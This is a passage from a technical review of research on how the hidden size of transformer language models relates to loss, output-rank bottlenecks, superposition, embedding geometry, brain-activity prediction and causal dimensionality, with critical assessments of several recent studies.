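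These experiments do not test the effect of hidden size, however, because the researchers kept it constant. They compensated for extra layers by making the feed-forward layers narrower, and performance started to decline when those layers became narrower than the token vectors.

Two studies from 2026 did vary the hidden size and reached opposite conclusions. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. They found that depth should grow faster than width. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 architectures with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that width should grow faster. If parameters grow in proportion to depth times width squared, their fits imply these changes for a model with ten times as many parameters:

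| | Number of layers | Hidden size |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | × 2.9 | × 1.9 |
| Fahim and Karim | × 1.4 | × 2.7 |

Neither fit is reliable outside the range it was fitted to. Extended to 7 billion parameters, the first would give a recommended depth of about 300 layers. Fahim and Karim found that, near that size, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32. The deeper model had 7 per cent fewer parameters, but by the 2020 scaling law this would raise the loss by only about half a per cent.

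Sun and colleagues did not tune training separately for each depth, which could explain part of the disagreement. They say their results do not provide a rule for large models. Their models processed text one byte at a time and had heads of only four dimensions, so they differ from ordinary language models in more than size.

Other recent comparisons of deeper and wider models give mixed results. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, not counting embeddings, and finds that the one with 36 layers consistently outperforms the one with 9 wider layers. *Falcon Perception* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, reports nearly equal scores for two versions with about 300 million parameters, one with 42 layers and a hidden size of 512 and the other with 20 layers and a hidden size of 768.

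The Falcon researchers also increased the hidden size while keeping the depth at 20 layers. Their classification score rose from 46.4 at a hidden size of 384 to 53.2 at 768, then fell to 52.4 at 896. This plateau resembles the one in the sorting experiment, but it is in task skill, and the wider models had more parameters.

### The softmax bottleneck

The hidden size d has a separate effect at the output layer, which uses the model's final vector, of length d, to compute a probability for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The layer stores one vector of length d per token and takes the dot product of each with the final vector. A softmax turns the resulting V scores, called logits, into probabilities.

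If the final vectors for many contexts form the rows of a matrix H, and the token vectors form the rows of W, the table of all logits is HWᵀ. Its rank is at most d, for the same reason that a head's comparison has rank at most d_k. The vocabulary size V is usually much larger than d, often 50,000 or more compared with a few thousand, so the model cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) traces this idea, called the softmax bottleneck, to a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues.

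Suppose a model with d = 2 has a vocabulary of four words, with these vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) |
| no | (−1, 0) |
| maybe | (0, 1) |
| perhaps | (0, −1) |

The model can make any one word almost certain by producing a long final vector in that word's direction. But it can't give "yes" and "no" probabilities close to ½ each. Their logits are equal only if the first coordinate of the final vector is zero, which makes both logits zero. The logits of "maybe" and "perhaps" are then y and −y, where y is the second coordinate, so lowering one raises the other, and "yes" and "no" can get at most 25 per cent each. A third dimension solves the problem if its coordinate is 1 for "yes" and "no" and 0 for the other two words.

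Real models have thousands of dimensions, and two recent results suggest that the limit on what they can express is less serious than it sounds. In one of them, *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, so the limit mainly affects unlikely tokens.

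Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit on real text using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from that data, counted which tokens followed each one, and fitted logits of rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, to the resulting distributions. The fit was far closer than the predictions of any trained Pythia model, including those with larger hidden sizes, so the bottleneck does not explain the models' errors on this sample. It is still unknown whether the same rank would suffice for many more contexts. The models made about 300 billion predictions during training.

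Godey and colleagues had earlier found that it takes 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions to accurately approximate tables of how often each token follows a given four-token context. But they approximated the probabilities, whereas the bottleneck limits the rank of the logits. The softmax can turn low-rank logits into a probability table of much higher rank, as it did for the eight tokens on a circle. Their result therefore need not contradict Izzo's, whose test is closer to what a model has to do.

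### Why small models get worse late in training

Godey and colleagues used the bottleneck to explain why the loss started to rise again late in training in small Pythia models, those with up to 410 million parameters. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6 per cent at its best checkpoint to 73.4 per cent at the end of training.

At about the same time, the final-layer vectors of the smallest models suddenly started to point in similar directions, and one direction came to dominate their output matrices. But the 410-million-parameter model's loss also rose without its final-layer vectors collapsing in this way. OPT-125M, a small model from another family, showed no strong collapse either.

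Small models also have fewer parameters, so this pattern alone does not show that the hidden size is responsible. To isolate the output layer, the researchers froze several trained models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and trained new output matrices of limited rank for them. Performance got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size, and this result is the source of the often-quoted threshold.

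Newer work confirms that a narrow output layer does harm, but it found gains from widening the layer beyond 1,000. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch, each with six layers and a hidden size of 4,096, and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the loss, and the average task score still rose by 0.55 points between ranks 2,048 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model matched the final loss of the rank-32 model with a sixteenth of the training data.

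The two experiments' results probably differ because they trained different parts of the model. In the first, the rest of the model was already trained, so a low rank could only limit its predictions. In the second, the narrow output layer also weakened the error signal that trained everything before it. But the newer experiment does not test the late decline, because it used only 11 billion tokens, while Pythia used 300 billion.

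Hidden size also seems to matter for this signal apart from parameter count. Godey and Artzi measured how much a small step along the error signal improves the predictions of released models. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have the same hidden size, gave almost identical curves.

A wider language model may therefore perform better because its output layer passes back more of the error signal, rather than because its features have more room. New output layers could separate the two effects. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route from the model to its predictions that is less affected by both forms of the bottleneck. Godey and Artzi tried three simpler repairs, including an extra penalty for losing the signal, but all of them slowed training.

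### What the researchers measured inside the models

None of these experiments varied only the hidden size while measuring how easy a model's features or mechanisms are to interpret. Most measured loss or task skill. The main exceptions examined other internal properties, and are by Chen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, 2026).

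| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Head size, number of heads, hidden size | Task skill, language modelling performance |
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Hidden size against depth, number of heads | Loss |
| Petty and colleagues | Feed-forward width against depth | Language modelling performance, task skill |
| Fahim and Karim | Hidden size against depth | Loss |
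| *Falcon Perception* | Hidden size, alone and against depth | Task skill |
| Godey and colleagues | Rank of the output layer; released models of several sizes | Loss, task skill, geometry of the last layer |
| Godey and Artzi | Rank of the output layer | Loss, task skill, error signal |
| Sun and colleagues | Hidden size against depth | Loss, sensitivity to the input |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden size | Agreement between error signals |
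| Chen and colleagues | Hidden size, depth, number of heads | Loss, how well heads can replace one another |

Zhang and colleagues computed the average error signal at one layer for a training sample and for a separate test sample. The two averages pointed in broadly the same direction more often in wider models, so a change that helps on the training sample is more likely to help on new text. This is a reason to expect wider models to train more easily, but it is little evidence of whether people can interpret their vectors.

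Sun and colleagues measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Among models with the same number of parameters, from 10 million upwards, those with lower-loss shapes were also less sensitive. The researchers say this measure does not count meaningful features.

The work of Chen and colleagues comes closest to the question of interpretability. They switched off one head, strengthened or weakened another head in the same layer by the best possible amount, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They did this in models with 12 layers, 64-dimensional heads and three hidden sizes:

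| Hidden size | Heads per layer | Damage repaired by the best substitute | Best of only two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 9 | 18.8% | 11.4% |
| 768 | 12 | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| 1,152 | 18 | 25.2% | 13.3% |

Heads in wider models were easier to replace, but much of the difference came from having more heads to choose from. The widest model also had more than three times as many parameters as the narrowest. Adding parameters by going from 12 to 18 layers at a hidden size of 768 barely changed the result.

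If other heads can take over a head's role, switching that head off harms the model less and reveals less about the head's role. Widening a model by adding heads could therefore make this common test harder to interpret, even if each head's features became cleaner.

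## Measurements on released language models of different hidden size

Llama 3.1 405B has a hidden size of 16,384, eight times that of TinyLlama 1.1B. It also has far more layers and parameters, and its developers trained it on different data. Researchers can examine the internals of both models without training new ones, but any difference they find could come from the hidden size, the number of layers, the parameter count or the training data.

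### Why loss might fall as hidden size grows

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that larger language models predict better partly because their features interfere less. The researchers extended the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. The toy models' loss is the squared error in recovering the features after compressing them to d dimensions.

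Under weak superposition, the network gives the d most common features their own directions and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling d lowers the loss by only about 13 per cent. If the frequencies do not follow a power law, the loss does not either.

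Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared error grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. When many directions are spread evenly, these squared overlaps average about 1/d, so doubling d roughly halves the error. The feature frequencies hardly affect this scaling. In networks with d from 8 to 1,024, the loss fell as a power of d, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency curves.

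This no longer holds when frequencies are very uneven. Only about d²/2 directions can keep their overlaps uniformly small, so any further features overlap more. Once α exceeds about 1.5, the exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1), a rule the researchers observed but did not fully derive. Language models should fall under the simpler case, because token frequencies have an α close to 1 and, even at d = 768, d²/2 is about 295,000, which is more than the number of tokens in most vocabularies.

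If this account is right, a language model already represents every token, so extra dimensions only reduce interference, and they do so gradually. Going from 768 to 12,288 dimensions lowers the typical overlap from 0.036 to 0.009, but the tokens still share directions.

### The test on four model families

The researchers treated each token as a feature and its vector in the output matrix as that feature's direction. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token's vector had nonzero length, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/d, but the data were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line.

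They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^a + floor,

with the same C and a for all models and a separate floor for each of the 16 pairs of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a series of DeepMind models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both are close to the predicted 1.

The overlaps are weak evidence for the theory, because output vectors that still pointed in random directions after training would pass the same test.

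The exponent could reflect how designers scale their models. The Chinchilla figure is the product of two others: the part of the loss that depends on size falls as N^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters, and N grows as d^2.52. If loss depends mainly on N, the exponent for d changes with the designers' habits:

| How parameters grow with hidden size | Implied exponent for d |
|---|---|
| As d² (number of layers fixed) | 0.70 |
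| As d^2.52 (Chinchilla) | 0.88 |
| As d³ (layers increase in proportion to d) | 1.05 |

An exponent near 1 could therefore arise even if interference plays no special role. The researchers acknowledge that depth increases with width in these families. They suggest that part of the loss comes from limited width and part from limited depth, and that designers keep the two roughly in balance, so both fall at about the same rate. But they do not know how the depth part behaves.

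Under the 1/d rule, a model with a hidden size of 4,288 should have 63 per cent less loss from interference than a model with a hidden size of 1,600. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports nearly equal losses for two models with these hidden sizes. Either the wider model's much smaller number of layers raised its loss about as much as the extra width lowered it, or interference contributes only a small part of the loss.

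Shi and colleagues also caution that a matching exponent is not enough to identify the mechanism. The prediction assumes that directions spread out roughly evenly, and they measured only the output matrix, not the layers where most of the computation happens. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

Among toy models of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, so the researchers recommend encouraging superposition to make small models perform better. Following this advice would make features overlap more, which could make the models harder to interpret.

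### Overlap between token embeddings

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) looked at the input side instead. For each of 45 released models, Guha scaled the token embeddings to length 1 and calculated the overlap between every pair. In many models, most overlaps are close to zero, with a longer tail of positive values from related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the boundary between incidental and meaningful similarity, and uses this value, ε, to estimate how much overlap the model tolerates between unrelated directions. Guha did not test the hypothesis that ε also applies to features inside the model.

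The models fall into two classes, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. Models in the second class mostly have smaller hidden sizes, but hidden size alone cannot explain the split. TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B both have d = 2,048, yet ε is 0.063 for TinyLlama and 0.282 for Llama.

A likelier cause is that nearly all the models in the second class are tied, meaning they use the same matrix for input embeddings and output vectors. In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the two uses need different arrangements. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models, so comparing small models with large ones often means comparing tied models with untied ones. Both classes have exceptions, and Guha does not settle on a cause.

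These figures also conflict with the finding that the mean squared overlap between output vectors is about 1/d. Qwen2.5-0.5B is tied, meaning its input and output embeddings share one matrix, so both studies measured the same matrix. Its ε is 0.36, so its mean squared overlap must be at least ε²/5, or 0.026, whatever the mean and standard deviation are. That is about 23 times 1/d, which is 0.0011 for this model. The 1/d rule therefore does not hold for every model in the four families, and tied models may account for some of the noise.

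### Do wider models keep their directions further apart?

Among the 31 models with low overlap, Guha reports that ε tends to fall as hidden size grows. By Guha's estimate, a model with d = 8,192 has room for about 240 million directions if ε is 0.05, and about 200 trillion if it is 0.09. Guha therefore suggests that larger models keep their directions further apart, which leaves room for fewer directions than they could otherwise fit.

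The estimate comes from a modified Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula. The standard formula gives Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, room for only eight directions. A constant fitted to random vectors raises this to 277, still far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs vectors much more efficiently than chance does. To imitate this, Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible, and found that the results closely followed

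k ≤ d · exp(dε²/1.293),

where k is the number of directions and ε is the largest overlap between any two of them. A version with four fitted constants matches slightly better and gives Llama 2 7B about 40 million directions. The simpler formula gives the same model about 2.2 billion. Two formulas that both fit the experiment well differ more than fiftyfold here, so neither is reliable this far beyond the tested range.

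A more basic problem is that ε has two meanings. In the formula, it is the most that any pair of directions may overlap, but the measurements set it at two standard deviations above the mean overlap. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about 12 million of Llama 2 7B's 512 million pairs exceed it. The same measurement on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would give an ε of about 0.031, regardless of the number of vectors. This is half of Llama 2 7B's value, so by this measure the trained embeddings are closer together than random ones.

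Random vectors also provide a baseline for the trend. Their ε is 2/√d, which falls as d grows without any training:

| Model | Hidden size | Measured ε | ε of random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
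| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Relative to chance, the embeddings in both families overlap more as the models get wider. In Llama 2, the overlap also increases in absolute terms, although Guha treats the 70B model as an exception. Across all 31 models, the correlation between hidden size and ε is only about −0.2, and it nearly disappears without Llama 3.1 405B.

Guha offers three explanations for the trend. There may be a limit to how many directions are useful, wide models may need less overlap to stay stable, or ε may fall with overall model size. The first two explain a tendency of wide models to limit overlap, but the data do not clearly show one, since geometry alone would make ε fall faster than it does. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B give little support to the third. They share a hidden size of 5,120 and have almost the same ε (0.053 and 0.056) despite their different parameter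 counts. Other models with that hidden size reach 0.075, so differences between families are about as large as the trend.

The ratio rises within the Llama families, perhaps because wide models use some of their extra room to place related tokens closer together than chance would. But Guha also found that the overlaps as a whole shift slightly above zero, and a shift common to all tokens would raise the ratio without adding any information about meaning.

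### Predicting brain activity

Bhalla and colleagues justify their interest in embedding dimension by claiming that larger hidden sizes often let language models encode syntax and meaning in more detail. Comparisons with brain recordings seem to support this. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the transcript to language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters and took each word's vector from every layer. They then used linear regression to predict the activity at each of 160 electrodes from these vectors, and tested the predictions on parts of the podcast they had not used to fit the regression.

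Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The vectors ranged from 768 to 8,192 numbers, so the regressions for larger models had more inputs. To control for this, Hong and colleagues reduced every model's vectors to the 50 directions along which they varied most. Scores fell overall, but larger models still did better, so their advantage does not come only from the extra inputs.

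One reviewer of an earlier version, *Scale matters*, noted in the published peer reviews that this reduction seemed to hurt larger models more. The researchers replied that the reduction can discard directions that vary little but still help predict brain activity. If so, larger models may hold more of the relevant information outside their 50 main directions. That would fit the idea that wide vectors encode more detail, but larger models are also where a regression would benefit most from having more inputs.

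A second control used four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The largest predicted brain activity significantly better than the smallest, so differences in training data cannot explain the whole effect. But hidden size, depth and parameter count all increased together. Hong and colleagues define model size as width and number of layers combined, and they never varied width alone.

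The position of the best-predicting layers makes depth a less likely explanation for the largest model's advantage. The smallest GPT-Neo model has 12 layers and gave its best predictions near layer 9. The largest has 44, and for most electrodes its best predictions came from roughly the first 11. The larger model's vectors were therefore better after a similar number of layers. This leaves hidden size and the number of weights per layer as plausible causes, although later layers can still influence what earlier ones learn during training.

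The study measured how well the vectors predicted brain activity overall, without separating syntax from meaning, so it does not show that larger models encode language in finer detail. Better prediction also does not make the vectors easier to interpret, because a regression can combine thousands of numbers that no one understands individually.

### How many directions affect the output

Some of a wide model's dimensions might have no effect on its output. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective number of directions in which small changes to its vectors affect the model's output. The value would be k if k directions mattered equally and the rest didn't matter at all, and it can't exceed the hidden size d.

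Computing this directly would take a great deal of computation, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of directions and rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few of them. They used lists of 16,384 to about a million directions for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has a hidden size of 2,304. They counted a direction as influential if its estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold. Making the list 64 times longer produced 15.6 times as many active directions but only 4.35 times as many influential ones, from 328 to 1,427. Extending the curve to an unlimited list gave an estimate of 1,990 influential directions, or 86 per cent of the hidden size.

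This estimate is too uncertain to show how many dimensions the model leaves unused. It is based on only four points, and its bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, which is from a quarter of the model's dimensions to more than twice as many as it has. A related measure that needs no threshold gave only about 280.

The entry count is also a doubtful measure of dimensions, because several entries can share a direction. When Sarkar and Deka randomized the part of the autoencoder that selects entries, the count rose to 3,040, more than the hidden size. Their autoencoders recovered none of the 50 known influential directions in a synthetic test.

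The abstract also reports that causal dimensionality is the same in Gemma-2-9B, which has a hidden size of 3,584. Both models had 328 influential entries, but this match was guaranteed because the researchers set each model's threshold to select the top 2 per cent of 16,384 entries. They acknowledge this and cite the distribution of the scores as evidence instead. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model gave 336 entries, so the two distributions are similar near that threshold.

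They tested only one list length for the 9B model, so they have no estimate of its causal dimensionality. If causal dimensionality were 1,990 in both models, the share of dimensions in use would fall from 86 per cent in the smaller model to 56 per cent in the 9B model, which would be good evidence that training leaves extra width unused.

### Varying hidden size alone

Before transformers, researchers studying word embeddings could change the dimension by itself. Methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector and can learn vectors of any length from the same text. Bhalla and colleagues cite findings that longer vectors are better up to a point of diminishing returns, and that the best length can depend on the task. In 2018, Yin and Shen analysed the choice of length as a trade-off between bias and variance. Vectors that are too short lose real patterns in how words occur together,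 while longer ones also fit noise in the data.

Widening a transformer also adds weights and usually heads, so isolating the effect of hidden size would take two sets of models. The first would vary hidden size while keeping depth, head size, vocabulary and training data fixed, with untied matrices throughout. The second would use the same hidden sizes but keep the number of parameters constant, for example by narrowing the feed-forward layers. An effect that appeared in both sets would be hard to attribute to parameter count. Each size would need several random seeds, and the measurements should include both interventions on features and overlaps compared with those of random vectors. Guha also calls for experiments that vary only the hidden size, but notes that they would be expensive.

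Researchers could test part of the interference theory with less compute by using existing models. In the experiments on output rank by Godey and colleagues and by Godey and Artzi, a low rank confined the token vectors to fewer dimensions, so the theory predicts that the loss above its floor falls roughly in inverse proportion to the rank. The experiment by Godey and colleagues is the better test because they froze the rest of each model, so a weaker error signal during training cannot explain the result.
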